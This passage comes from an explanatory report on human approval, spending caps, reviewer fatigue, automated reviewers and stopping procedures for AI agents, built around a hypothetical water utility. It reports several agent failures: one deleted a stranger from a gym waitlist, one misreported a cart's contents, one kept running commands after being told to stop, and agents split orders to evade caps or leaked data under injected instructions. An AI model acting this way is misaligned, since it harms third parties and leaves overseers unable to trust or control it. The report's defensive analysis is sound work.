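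The same applies to customer replies. Suppose the agent misreads a notice about discoloured water and gives all 300 people who write that day the same wrong advice. Approving each reply is still poor value, but checking the standard answer once, before the agent starts using it, costs $3 and prevents $84 of expected loss.

The company therefore needs cumulative caps, which limit the total an agent can do before a person has to approve more. With a cap of $2,000 a week on unreviewed orders, the fifth $500 order in a week would wait for a manager, however harmless it looked. Tsipursky calls the general idea an authority budget, meaning the most delegated power an agent can use before it needs human approval. In *Agent-Native Applications* (2026), the software that coordinates a group of agents likewise triggers a review when costs accumulate or the overall pattern looks unusual, even if no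 single step would justify one.

An agent, or someone manipulating it, can get around a badly designed spending cap. If the company limits spending per supplier, the agent can divide an order among several suppliers. If it limits each agent separately, one agent can pass part of the work to another, which is why Song wants budgets to hold across the whole chain of delegation. An attacker who spent the full $2,000 allowed by a weekly cap could spend $104,000 in a year, so the company also needs a cap over a longer period. The gateway, rather than the agent, should keep the running totals.

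Running totals should cover physical settings as well as money. Six reductions of 0.05 milligrams per litre would take the chlorine dose from 0.8 to 0.5, and an operator might approve each one as a minor adjustment. The approval screen should show the total change since the start of the week beside the new proposal.

*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) derives a related result for the share of actions that an agent should take without review. In its formula, the expected cost per action is

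> T(a) = c(1 − a) + ha(1 + βa)

Here a is the share of actions that nobody reviews, c is the cost of one review, h is the expected harm from one unreviewed action, and β measures how quickly errors spread through other unreviewed actions. If errors don't spread, the best policy is to review everything when h is larger than c and nothing when it is smaller. If they do spread, each additional unreviewed action adds more expected harm than the last. In the paper's example, the best policy is to review about a fifth of actions when h is about a third of c, and about 92% of them when h reaches 80% of c.

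That is a good argument for caps even when little is at stake in each action. But the formula has no term for errors that a reviewer misses, so it overstates how effective review is. It also gives only the share of the agent's actions to review, so the company still has to decide which fifth a person should see.

### Where the estimates fail

No company knows p for a new agent, which matters most when p is likely to be near the threshold for requiring approval. Dosing proposals would still justify approval unless fewer than one in 28,000 was wrong, and customer replies wouldn't justify it until more than 21% were wrong, so the company can misjudge either rate badly and still make the right choice. For a $500 chemical order, however, approval becomes worthwhile once p rises from 1% to just over 1.4%, and it would take thousands of orders to tell those two rates apart.

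The agent's error rate, p, is 1% in ordinary use, but an attacker who has found a message that reliably misleads it can raise p to 100%. The attacker will also choose the most damaging action the rule lets through. At that error rate, even the $500 order justifies approval, since the loss prevented is $350. Wherever strangers' text can influence an action, the company should calculate with the error rate under attack. The ordinary error rate is a better guide for the separate ordering agent, which doesn't read the public's email.

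L is even harder to estimate, because rare disasters can make up nearly all of it. Suppose that most wrong chlorine doses do no lasting harm, but one in 1,000 causes an outbreak of disease that costs $2 billion. The average loss is then $2 million, the figure in the table. At four proposals a day, the agent would make about seven wrong ones a year, so even without human approval the company would expect an outbreak only about once every 140 years. The company could never tell from its own records whether one wrong dose in 1,000 or one in 10,000 causes an outbreak.

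That uncertainty doesn't change whether dosing needs approval, but it does matter for an action such as postponing the calibration of a chlorine sensor, which looks like routine maintenance. Suppose 1% of postponements are mistakes. If one mistake in 10,000 led to the same outbreak, approval would prevent $1,400 of expected loss each time. If it were one in 100 million, approval would prevent 14 cents. Whether postponement needs approval therefore depends on a guess about how often mistakes cause outbreaks.

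Sharma and Pursiainen make a similar argument about AI systems, which learn from past data and struggle with cascading failures that the data doesn't contain. In some crises, people can work out the causes only afterwards, and in others they never can. A manager estimating L also struggles to account for failures that haven't happened before.

### An irreversible action in a trivial task

In August 2026, Australia's ABC News reported that a man named Andrew had asked an AI agent to book him into gym classes. He was using OpenClaw, an open-source agent program, running Anthropic's Claude, according to The Next Web's *An AI agent deleted a stranger from a gym waitlist*. The agent found that it could book classes further ahead than the gym allowed. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for another class, and the agent removed the stranger who was first.

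The booking system had let the agent cancel another customer's place but would not let it restore the place when Andrew told it to. That customer could only rejoin at the end of the list, and apparently nobody told them what had happened.

The accounts differ on how far Andrew prompted this. The Next Web reports that the agent removed the stranger before he asked about moving up. *AI Genie in the Wild* (Schneier on Security, 2026) quotes an ABC passage in which he asks whether he can go to the top of the list, and the agent answers that it has already removed someone while testing what it could do. The details come from Andrew and the agent's messages, and the booking software company would not discuss them. Nobody suggests that he approved the removal. The Australian Signals Directorate (2026) cited the case as an example of specification gaming, in which an agent achieves its objective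 through a loophole that conflicts with what the user wanted.

The approval rule would probably have missed it. Anyone estimating the harm from a bad gym booking might put p at 1% and L at $20, which makes approval worth 14 cents. Those figures are for the task Andrew set, but the harm came from a different action the agent took along the way. A company therefore has to assess each action an agent can take, including those that no sensible task would seem to need. For example, it has to assess booking a place separately from cancelling somebody else's, even if the same software does both.

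The loss also fell on a stranger, who had not agreed to anything and would not be counted in Andrew's estimate of L. The Australian Signals Directorate advises keeping a person in the loop, particularly where an agent may deal with other people's services or affect other users.

The water company could make the same mistake with repair visits if it let the email agent rearrange appointments. A cancelled visit can't always be restored, even though the agent can book another, because a different household may have taken the slot by then. The first household could then wait another week with a leaking pipe. Someone should try reversing an action before the company classes it as reversible.

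### Actions that always wait for a person

Some actions should have a fixed rule regardless of the calculation. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners recommend that a person review or approve system resets, transfers of data out of the network and deletions of critical records. They also recommend quarantining any request to delete logs until a person approves it. *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026) gives further examples, including permanently blocking a bank account and restarting a safety-critical industrial process.

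In most of these cases, the estimates are least reliable where a mistake would do the most damage. A fixed rule also makes it harder for the people in charge to weaken the approval requirement quietly. A manager who finds approvals tedious can lower the estimated probability p a little each quarter until the calculation no longer requires them, and without a record of disasters nobody can prove the manager wrong. Removing a fixed rule takes an open decision that other people can question.

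The water company might always require a person's approval for dosing changes, new suppliers, changes to a supplier's bank details, and cancellations that affect a customer. Sensor calibration should also require approval, because the company can't estimate the loss from postponing it.

Other actions should be blocked outright, with no option to approve them. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a gate that first blocks anything on a list of forbidden actions, then allows anything on a list of low-risk ones, and sends the rest to a person. At the water company, the forbidden list might include switching off a chlorine alarm, so that a tired operator couldn't approve it by mistake. Sending the rest to a person is also a safe default for actions that nobody thought to classify. If Andrew's agent had had a gate like this, he would have received a request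 for approval before it cancelled a stranger's place.

Too many fixed rules can defeat their purpose, because each one takes some of the reviewers' attention, and people who see too many requests start to approve them by reflex. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) recommends setting a maximum sustainable load for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the system must slow down, pause its low-priority agents or bring in more reviewers. One operator can easily review the water company's four dosing proposals a day, but could not keep up with 300 emails.

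### Who sets the approval points

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners say that system designers or operators must decide when an action needs approval, and must not delegate that decision to the agent.

Many agents instead use a model to decide whether a proposed action needs human approval. *Magentic-UI* (2025), which describes a system for people and agents working together, includes a prompt for this decision. The model should answer yes when the action is irreversible or potentially harmful, such as making a purchase or submitting a form, or when the model is unsure. This check can catch cases that no rule anticipated, but text that misled the agent can mislead the check too.

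Putting the rule in the agent's own instructions has the same weakness. After the gym incident, the TechRadar journalist Graham Barlow began adding a line to every prompt telling the agent to take no irreversible action without asking, The Next Web reports. The line is easy to add and may well help, but the agent still decides what counts as irreversible. A company can use a model's judgement safely if the model can only add approval requirements. The water company's policy decision point could hold an order that a model flags as suspicious, but it should never release an order on the basis of a model's assessment that it is harmless.

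The designer knows which actions the software can take, but only the plant's operators know which of them are dangerous at their site. At the water company, a plant engineer should set the approval points for dosing, and the purchasing manager should set those for orders. Neither should be able to change them from an account that the agent can use.

They also have to decide what an approval covers. Song would have the system stop and save its state before the action takes effect, and tie the approval to one item and a stated scope. An operator who approves 1.0 milligrams per litre at one works has not approved it at the other. If the operator refuses, the agent must not try to get the same result through another tool or another agent.

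The approval process also needs a rule for requests that nobody answers in time. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)*, such a request either ends or stays on hold, and is never treated as approved. For a dosing proposal, this means the existing dose stays in place. That is usually safe, but the dose may be too low in a hot week, so an unanswered proposal should also alert a second operator.

### What the EU AI Act requires

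Article 14 of the EU AI Act sets out the human oversight that high-risk systems, such as the dosing adviser, would need in the EU. The European Commission's *Article 14* requires oversight measures to match the system's risks, autonomy and setting, but doesn't list actions that need approval. The supplier can build the measures into the system or specify them for the user to put in place.

The people overseeing the system must be able to understand what it can and can't do, notice when it behaves abnormally and interpret its output correctly. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. They need the power to disregard, override or reverse the output, and to halt the system in a safe state with a stop button or something similar. The European Commission's *Article 26* requires the organisation using the system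 to give this job to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

A supplier could apparently meet much of this with a supervisor and a stop button. Sharma and Pursiainen point out that the Act doesn't prohibit fully automated operation. But if an action takes effect at once and can't be reversed, a person can override the system only before it acts. It is therefore reasonable to argue that effective oversight of such actions means approval, even though the article never uses the word.

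These duties may not apply to many existing systems. According to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026), a high-risk system already in use when the duties start in December 2027 comes under the Act only if its design changes significantly afterwards. A dosing adviser that a private utility installed in 2026 could remain exempt for years, unless replacing its underlying model counted as a significant change.

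### When two people must agree

Article 14 requires two people's confirmation only when a system identifies someone remotely from a face or another physical trait. The organisation can't act on the match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it. Both may come from the same organisation, and one may be the system's operator. According to the Act's introductory text, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, the requirement exists because a wrong match can have serious consequences for the person concerned. EU or national law can waive it in policing, migration, border control and asylum where it would be disproportionate.

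For everything else, a company has to decide for itself. The approval rule extends to a second reviewer, who can catch only what the first one missed, so the loss prevented is p × L × (1 − d) × d. For a dosing change, a second reviewer prevents a loss of $2,100 at a cost of $50, and a third prevents $630. On these figures, adding each reviewer up to the fifth prevents more loss than it costs, but no water company would accept five reviewers for four routine proposals a day.

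The calculation is wrong because it treats the reviewers as independent. Two operators who look at the same screen and trust the same faulty sensor will tend to miss the same error. Each may also check less carefully because the other is checking too. A second reviewer helps most when they have different information or a different interest in the outcome. One operator could read the agent's proposal while the other checks the plant's own instruments, and neither should see the other's answer first.

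Requiring a second approver also protects against an insider, or an intruder with a stolen password, who could otherwise approve their own request. The water company should require two people for actions that would weaken its other controls, such as widening the permitted range of chlorine doses, raising a spending cap or deleting logs. These changes are rare and usually not urgent, so the delay does little harm. For routine doses, one operator is probably enough as long as the guard on the controller still enforces its limits.

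The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners propose a version of this for agents. Several agents would have to agree on actions with moderate stakes, and high-stakes actions would need a person's approval as well. Agreement between agents takes little time or money, but agents that run on the same model and read the same text can all make the same mistake. If the water company wanted a second agent to check chemical orders, that agent should work from separate stock records and, ideally, run on a model from a different developer.

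## Whether human reviewers catch the errors

The approval rule in the previous section assumed that a reviewer catches 70% of wrong actions, but that figure was invented. In experiments from 2026, reviewers caught from 14% to 76%, depending on who they were, what they could see and how often something was wrong. A company can't work out its own rate from the approval log, because the log records the same name and time whether the operator studied a proposal or clicked without reading it.

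An approval point can fail in this way because reviewers get too many requests, have too little information to judge them, or have stopped checking after a long run of correct outputs.

### Too many requests

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, can ask its user for permission before it runs a command or changes a file. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of these requests. This rate alone is weak evidence of careless review, since most commands are harmless and a careful reviewer would approve them too. Users do reject 39% of the plans that Claude Code presents for approval. But about 62% of users have avoided permission requests by switching the checks off or clicking "don't ask again" for shell commands, and a quarter of interactive sessions start with the checks off.

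Smaller studies suggest why. Of 16 agent users in *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), only three read permission requests carefully, and 13 clicked "Always Allow" to get rid of them. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents damaging files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105. In 80 of those, the user had let the agent approve its own actions because the alternative was to answer hundreds of requests in a session. One developer interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) often approved requests without much thought because they were rushing to finish something. Researchers call the general problem approval fatigue.

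Anthropic also tested whether reviewers catch a dangerous command. Through a research vendor, it hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6%, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% when the command appeared early in a session and about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

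There are reasons to discount these numbers. The testers had less to lose than developers working on their own code, and Anthropic was making a case for automating the approvals. The testers who had already answered 50 requests may also have been the quickest to approve from the start. Still, the 13.6% catch rate would have to be about five times as high to reach 70%.

As users gain experience, they seem to move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. In an earlier Anthropic study, new users let Claude Code run without asking in about 20% of sessions, as The Decoder reports. Blockchain News adds that the share passes 40% by the time users have run 750 sessions, but that experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5%. Watching and stepping in can work for code, which a developer can usually restore, but it wouldn't work for a chemical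 order that goes out in a second.

### How many requests one person can handle

A reviewer who needs 3 minutes per request can handle 20 an hour. A company that sends 20 an hour will still get into trouble, because requests arrive in clumps and some take longer than others. The simplest model of this is the M/M/1 queue, which has one reviewer, random arrivals and variable review times. The average time from a request's arrival to the decision is

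> W = 1 / (μ − λ)

where μ is the number of requests the reviewer can handle in an hour and λ is the number that arrive.

| Requests an hour | Share of time the reviewer is busy | Average time to a decision |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 30% | 4 minutes |
| 12 | 60% | 7.5 minutes |
| 15 | 75% | 12 minutes |
| 19 | 95% | 60 minutes |
| 20 | 100% | The queue grows without limit |

Increasing the load from 15 requests an hour to 19, or by about a quarter, makes each request take five times as long on average. If the reviewer at 19 an hour spends 2 minutes on each request instead of 3, that average falls from 60 minutes to about 5.5. A busy approval point therefore rewards skimming, because a manager watching the delay would see a large improvement but would not see in those figures the errors the reviewer missed.

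For the water company, 300 customer emails over an eight-hour day come to 37.5 an hour. Two reviewers sharing one queue would be busy 94% of the time, and each reply would take about 25 minutes to get through the queue and review. The reviewers would have almost no spare time to handle extra emails if a pipe burst.

Some requests can't wait even 12 minutes. *Human-AI interaction in safety-critical network infrastructures* (Mussi, Metelli and colleagues, 2025) describes how power grid operators calculate a "last time to decide" by subtracting the time an action needs to work from the deadline for its effect. When a power line is overloaded, for example, operators have to act before the heat makes it expand so far that it disconnects automatically. The water company could sort its queue by this time instead of by arrival. If a higher dose takes three hours (an invented figure) to reach the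 far end of the network and has to be there by 2 p.m., the operator must decide by 11 a.m.

Plant operators ran into the same limits with alarms. On September 25, 1998, explosions at an Australian gas plant killed two people, injured eight and cut off Melbourne's gas for two weeks. Investigators found that control-room operators routinely ignored alarms, according to a briefing from HPOG, an oil and gas industry group. The operators got 300 to 400 alarms a day, and 8,500 during one incident.

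EEMUA, a British-based association of equipment users, published limits in 1999 on how many alarms an operator should receive. According to Chemical Processing's *How Many Alarms Can an Operator Handle?*, the goal is less than one alarm every ten minutes; two in that time are manageable, and five will probably demand too much. The American standard ISA-18.2 is similar. Guidance from IChemE, the chemical engineers' institution, draws on both documents. It describes an alarm flood as a rate too high to manage, such as more than ten alarms in ten minutes, and considers the flood over when the rate drops below five in ten minutes.

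These limits are hard to meet. *Achieving Effective Alarm System Performance* (2005) covered 37 operator consoles in refining and petrochemicals. Only about a third met the goal in normal operation, and roughly another quarter were in the manageable range.

The reviewer's theoretical 20 requests an hour is more than three every ten minutes, which exceeds EEMUA's manageable level. EEMUA's goal would allow about six an hour. Approval requests differ from alarms, but both make someone stop, work out what is happening and decide. Six to 12 requests an hour would therefore be a sounder basis for a company's planning than dividing 60 minutes by three minutes per request.

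### Too little to judge by

In 31 of the reports in *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*, the approval request gave the user too little information. A user asked to approve a set-up script sees one short, familiar command, but approving it lets any code in the script run.

Sometimes no single request reveals the error. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send only summary totals to an outside auditor. Hidden instructions in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice records into a report. The agent then asks to send the report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name is ordinary, so a careful reviewer who sees only that request has no reason to refuse.

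To find out what would help reviewers catch errors, researchers split 80 volunteers into four groups, each with a different approval screen. Every volunteer made 12 decisions, half of them on unsafe requests.

| What the screen showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 seconds |
| The exact action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 seconds |
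| The action, the user's original instruction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 seconds |
| The same facts, with the overall consequence stated and linked to the log | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts, and it is less certain that organising those facts helped. After adjustment, the last screen cut unsafe approvals by 7.9 percentage points compared with the full log, but the 95% interval runs from a cut of 19.7 points to an increase of 3.8. The last screen also doubled the time per decision compared with the short description, which would halve the number of requests a reviewer could handle in the queue above.

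Showing people everything the agent did isn't enough either. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched 12 employees of a large technology company use a web-browsing agent that listed each step. The lists were long and repetitive, and people missed small errors that mattered. Ten of 12 attempts to compare the price of aquarium passes ended with a wrong answer. The researchers then designed a clearer display and tested it on 12 people, who found errors faster, but their accuracy didn't improve meaningfully. When they missed an error, they were more confident that the agent was right.

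### Trust built by a good record

Aviation researchers studied automation bias long before language models existed, but some of the clearest measurements come from medicine. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, inexperienced readers' accuracy fell from 80% to 20%, and very experienced readers' from 82% to 46%. Because the researchers made up the suggestions, the experiment doesn't measure how often radiologists err with a real product, but it does show that expertise gave only partial protection.

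Training in AI doesn't remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial in Pakistan in which 44 doctors diagnosed six written cases. All had completed a 20-hour course on AI that covered how to evaluate its output critically, and all could choose to consult ChatGPT's recommendations. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the recommendations for three of the cases. Those doctors scored 73% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 85% for the others, a difference of 14 percentage points after adjustment.

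People reviewing an agent's work can feel careful and still miss errors. Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, gave 36 programmers six tasks with a coding agent. In two of the tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that passed the automatic checks. The instructions had warned that those checks covered only basic functions. Participants fixed the defect in 28 of 71 usable attempts. Among the failures with a confidence rating, 79% were rated four or five out of five. Participants spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the defect and 5.8 minutes where they missed it. Those with more programming skill did better, but more experience with AI agents didn't help.

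*Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) had people from outside the software industry supervise an agent through a simulated day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as reading private messages or buying a lounge pass.

| Study | Reviewers | Errors among the items reviewed | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
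| Anthropic | 1,053 paid testers | One dangerous command per session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 programmers | A hidden defect in one task in three | 39% |
| Hossain and colleagues, short description | 20 volunteers | Half | 45% |
| Yan, every action needs approval | 34 non-technical people | Seven in 18 | 60% |
| Hossain and colleagues, best screen | 20 volunteers | Half | 76% |

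Reviewers caught the smallest share of errors in the study where errors were rarest. The studies differ in too many ways to prove that rarity was the cause, but that explanation would fit the older research. *Artificial intelligence, bias and clinical safety* notes that people are least likely to catch an error when a system has been generally reliable, they are doing several tasks at once and their shift is ending. In the invented example earlier, the water company's operators would see only about seven wrong dosing proposals a year, so a laboratory test in which half the requests are bad probably overstates the share of errors they would catch.

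Long use may also erode the skills that review depends on. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes this as a modern case of what the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge in 1983 called an irony of automation. The more a system does, the less practice its operator gets for when it fails. An operator who hasn't worked out a chlorine dose in a year may no longer notice that 1.4 milligrams per litre is odd for a cool week. The paper recommends rotating reviewers, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their practical skills.

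### Green's critique of oversight rules

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 policies that call for people to oversee algorithms used by governments, for instance when judges decide whether to release defendants before trial. Green objects that most research suggests people can't reliably do what these policies expect, and that the policies make faulty algorithms look acceptable because agencies can point to the person overseeing them. When something goes wrong, the vendor and the agency can shift the blame to that person, who is often a junior employee.

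Green would require an agency to justify in writing why an algorithm suits the decision and to provide evidence that the planned human oversight works. The agency could adopt the algorithm only after public review and approval. If the algorithm is unsuitable for the job, adding a human reviewer doesn't make it acceptable.

Green's survey concerns decisions about people's lives rather than infrastructure, but his argument applies well to the EU AI Act's requirement that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias. The doctors in Pakistan had trained in evaluating AI output and still did worse when that output was wrong. A utility following Green's argument would measure how many bad proposals its operators catch before relying on their review.

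### Choosing better requests and approving plans

The obvious remedy seems to be to send reviewers fewer requests, and the alarm engineers' method is a good place to start. They remove any alarm that doesn't indicate a problem an operator needs to act on. A company can likewise stop asking for approval where no reviewer would ever have grounds to refuse.

But fewer requests don't guarantee better decisions. Yan had one group set standing rules in advance for spending, sending, deleting and reading private data. Requests fell from 18 to about 11 per person, but the group blocked only 97 of 245 excessive actions (40%), compared with 60% among people who were asked about every action. Participants chose "ask me" for 114 of their 140 rules, and when the agent asked, they approved two-thirds of the excessive actions. Some of this group joined after random assignment had ended, which weakens the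 comparison. The result still suggests that people like to put off a decision until the agent asks, and then approve the action.

*Options, Not Clicks* limits what "Always Allow" covers. In an ordinary system, that click can give an agent unrestricted use of a tool, but in the tested design it applies only within a specific boundary, such as certain files. People can then dismiss repeated requests without granting unrestricted use, which is more realistic than expecting them to read each one.

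Approving one plan instead of 20 steps gives the reviewer a single decision worth some thought. Anthropic's 39% rejection rate is encouraging, but it doesn't measure safety, since users may reject a plan just because they prefer another design. Reviewers can also trust a plan too much. Mitchell and her co-authors cite research in which experienced developers treated an agent's plan as a "faithful proxy" for what it would do. In the studies by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, people often defended a wrong answer because the agent had followed a reasonable process.

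Plan approval is therefore safer when software enforces the plan. CaMeL, described earlier, fixes the steps before the agent reads any untrusted text, so a manager could approve those steps and know that a stranger's email can't add another. An ordinary agent may depart from the plan after the manager approves it.

### Evidence the agent did not write

One participant in Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues' first study used an agent to order a pizza and two side dishes. The agent logged that it had put three items in the cart. The participant believed the log, but the cart held only two.

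Reviewers need evidence that doesn't depend on the agent's account. In the design by Hossain and colleagues, a separate monitor records which files the agent used and what it made from them. The monitor detected 89.2% of 120 violations in a test with no human participants. When it also blocked actions, the share of one agent's runs with unsafe effects fell from 43.3% to 5.0%. Reviewers don't see the violations it misses, so they can be wrongly reassured.

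The plant's own instruments already give the water company independent evidence about chlorine. The company's approval screen should show the agent's explanation last or leave it out, and the operator could write down a dose before seeing the agent's number.

*A Conceptual Framework for AI-based Decision Systems in Critical Infrastructures*, by Leyli-abadi, Bessa and colleagues, describes a related approach in a power grid control room. A tool called GridOptions presents the transmission operator with evidence for and against several options, so the operator has to choose among them instead of accepting or rejecting one recommendation. The paper reports no figures on whether this catches more errors.

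The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a randomised experiment with 2,784 people, who were less likely to correct an AI system's wrong suggestions when doing so took extra work. An approval screen that requires one click to approve but a written reason to reject could therefore lead reviewers to approve more errors.

### Planted test errors

Airport security measures screeners' attention on the job by using software to insert a false image of a weapon or bomb into the X-ray of a real bag. The machine then shows the screener that the image was a test and whether they caught it. Supervisors get a detection rate for each screener, and screeners see threats often enough to keep looking for them.

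There is little evidence for doing this with AI agents. The closest is the experiment by Dissanayake and colleagues, which also included tasks where the agent's code failed visibly. Participants caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a visible failure, but only 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. The numbers are tiny, but they suggest that the extra attention after a failure fades quickly, so occasional tests might be better at measuring attention than maintaining it. Participants fixed 28% of hidden defects in the first half of the study and 51% in the second, after seeing their first-half results, though practice may explain some of the improvement.

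If the water company plants one false dosing proposal a week and its operators catch 36 of the 52 in a year, their measured catch rate is 69%, and the true rate probably lies between about 56% and 80%. That measurement would replace the invented 70% in the approval rule. The tests have to resemble mistakes the agent could make, because operators will catch an obvious error such as a dose of 50 milligrams per litre and learn nothing from it. The policy decision point also has to discard every planted proposal, even if someone approves it, so that a test can never change the water.

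### Automated reviewers

The remedy with the most published numbers is a second AI model that checks each action. Anthropic now uses one by default for many Claude Code users. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains that the second model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the agent's explanations, so the agent can't persuade it to make a bad decision. A fast filter flags anything doubtful for a slower check.

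Among 10,000 real actions by Anthropic's staff, the full system wrongly flagged 0.4% of the harmless ones. It missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond its instructions, and 5.7% of 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data. With only 52 real cases, the true miss rate for such cases could plausibly be from 9% to 30%. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the reviewer had identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, it might take "clean up" as permission to overwrite shared work.

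In the experiment with 1,053 testers, the automated reviewer blocked 89% of the dangerous commands that people saw, and its performance didn't decline as sessions went on. It did far worse in an outside test built from 128 deliberately ambiguous scenarios, for which Machine Heart's *Can Claude Code’s Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* reports a miss rate of 81%. Published miss rates run from under 6% to 81%, depending on the test, so a company would have to test a reviewer on the company's own work.

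How useful such a reviewer is to the people who check its flags depends on how often it raises false alarms. If agents took 10,000 actions in a week and ten were dangerous, the full system, at Anthropic's rates for real actions, would flag about eight of the dangerous ones and 40 harmless ones. A person could examine those 48 properly, and one in six would be a real problem, compared with one in a thousand among all the actions. Anthropic's fast filter alone misses fewer dangerous actions, 6.6% instead of 17%, but it would send that person about 850 harmless ones.

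Even when a model screens the actions first, people still miss errors. In another of Yan's groups, a model screened the 18 actions, allowed eight and passed the other ten to the participants, including all seven that exceeded the user's request. The participants blocked 54% of the excessive actions, slightly less than the people who had reviewed everything. Anthropic's product mostly avoids sending blocked actions to people. It returns them to the agent, which looks for a safer way, and usually involves the user only after repeated blocks or when the agent asks.

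The main objection to automated review is that two models may share blind spots. Anthropic's reviewer is a Claude model, so whatever in training led the agent to misjudge a command could lead the reviewer to misjudge it too. Withholding the agent's explanations and the text it has read removes one way for the same deception to reach both models, but it doesn't remove any blind spots they share from training.

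In Anthropic's experiment, human testers caught six (5%) of the 116 dangerous commands that the automated reviewer missed, and 15% of the ones it blocked. The testers and the reviewer tended to miss the same commands, perhaps because some were hard for anyone to recognise. Two models from one developer could well have more misses in common because they share training, though these figures don't measure that. A chlorine guard with fixed limits has no such training, which is a good reason to keep it whatever else reviews the dose.

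Anthropic recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. The water company could use an automated reviewer to flag suspicious dosing proposals, but the operator should still decide whether to approve each one. There are only four a day, too few to cause the approval fatigue that an automated reviewer could relieve.

### Why imperfect review is still worth having

Much of the most discouraging evidence about human reviewers comes from people with little at stake. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) compared 13 studies of automation bias and found it weaker or absent when experts did tasks from their own jobs. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), cadets at the US Military Academy followed wrong AI advice on easy identification tasks in an estimated 8.3% of cases, compared with 18.2% for the general public.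 Water operators who drink the water they treat have more at stake than paid testers, so they may catch more errors.

People can also prevent harm without identifying the error. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents* (2025), people supervising an agent were less likely to fall for manipulative web designs in 14 of 16 tasks. They often stopped the agent simply because it did something unexpected. This habit would be valuable in a control room. However, people in the study also divided their attention between the agent's plan and its actions, and missed some of what it did.

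Review makes someone responsible, which seems to change how people behave. *Check the box!* cites flight-simulator research in which people accountable for overall performance or accuracy showed less automation bias. Warning participants about the bias and encouraging them to verify also helped. Adding a second crew member didn't, which is another reason to give two approvers different evidence. Green's worry about scapegoats still applies, so the company should hold operators responsible only if they have time to check, independent readings and real authority to refuse.

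An approval point may also deter people. An employee who wants to slip through an order from a friend's company can't be sure that the manager will miss it, and even a small chance of being caught may be enough to stop them if they would lose their job. Reviewers also catch obvious errors far more easily than subtle ones. The programmers, for example, caught the agent's errors when its code failed visibly.

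The best argument for keeping a weak reviewer is the approval rule. If the operator catches only 13.6% of wrong doses instead of 70%, approval still prevents $1,360 of expected loss per proposal and costs $50. But $8,640 of the original $10,000 expected loss remains, compared with $3,000 at a 70% catch rate. The water company should keep the operator's approval and set the limits on its chlorine guard as if the operator will miss most errors.

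## Stopping an AI system, falling back and recovering

If the water company's operators miss most errors, some harmful actions will get through. The company then has to stop the agent, keep the water safe without it and repair whatever it changed.

### How long a stop takes

Stopping an agent has four parts: detecting the problem, deciding to stop, cutting off the agent's ability to act, and confirming that it has really stopped. The number of harmful actions in the meantime is at most

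> action rate × total time to stop

Suppose a fault makes the email agent overwrite 60 customer records a minute (all figures here are invented). A clerk notices after 9 minutes and needs 5 more to reach a manager who can authorise a stop. An engineer takes 1 minute to cut the agent off and another to check that the changes have ended. The whole response takes 16 minutes and leaves 960 wrong records. If the gateway allowed only 2 writes a minute, the same response would leave 32.

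Noticing and deciding took 14 of the 16 minutes, so a faster stop button would hardly help. Letting the clerk stop the agent without asking anyone would save up to 5 minutes, or 300 records. The limit of 2 a minute would cause little delay, because 300 emails over an eight-hour day come to less than one a minute.

But a rate limit can make a fault harder to notice. If 2 wrong records a minute went unnoticed for eight hours, the total would again be 960. The company therefore needs an alert on the day's total as well as a limit on the rate.

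The calculation also counts every action equally. TechRadar's *48,000 files deleted in 103 seconds* describes an alleged case in which a coding agent deleted about 466 files a second, too fast for anyone to step in. A single command can also delete an entire database, and a rate limit would let it through. Such commands need a person's approval or a built-in delay before they take effect.

### What has to be cut off

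Telling an agent to stop doesn't reliably stop it. Crane reports in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that in December 2025, a user of the coding tool Cursor typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the instruction, then ran more commands. A member of Cursor's team publicly attributed the failure to a critical bug.

Ending the agent's main program may not be enough either, because several things can outlast it.

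| What to cut off | Why it can keep going |
|---|---|
| Credentials | A copied key works until it expires or someone revokes it |
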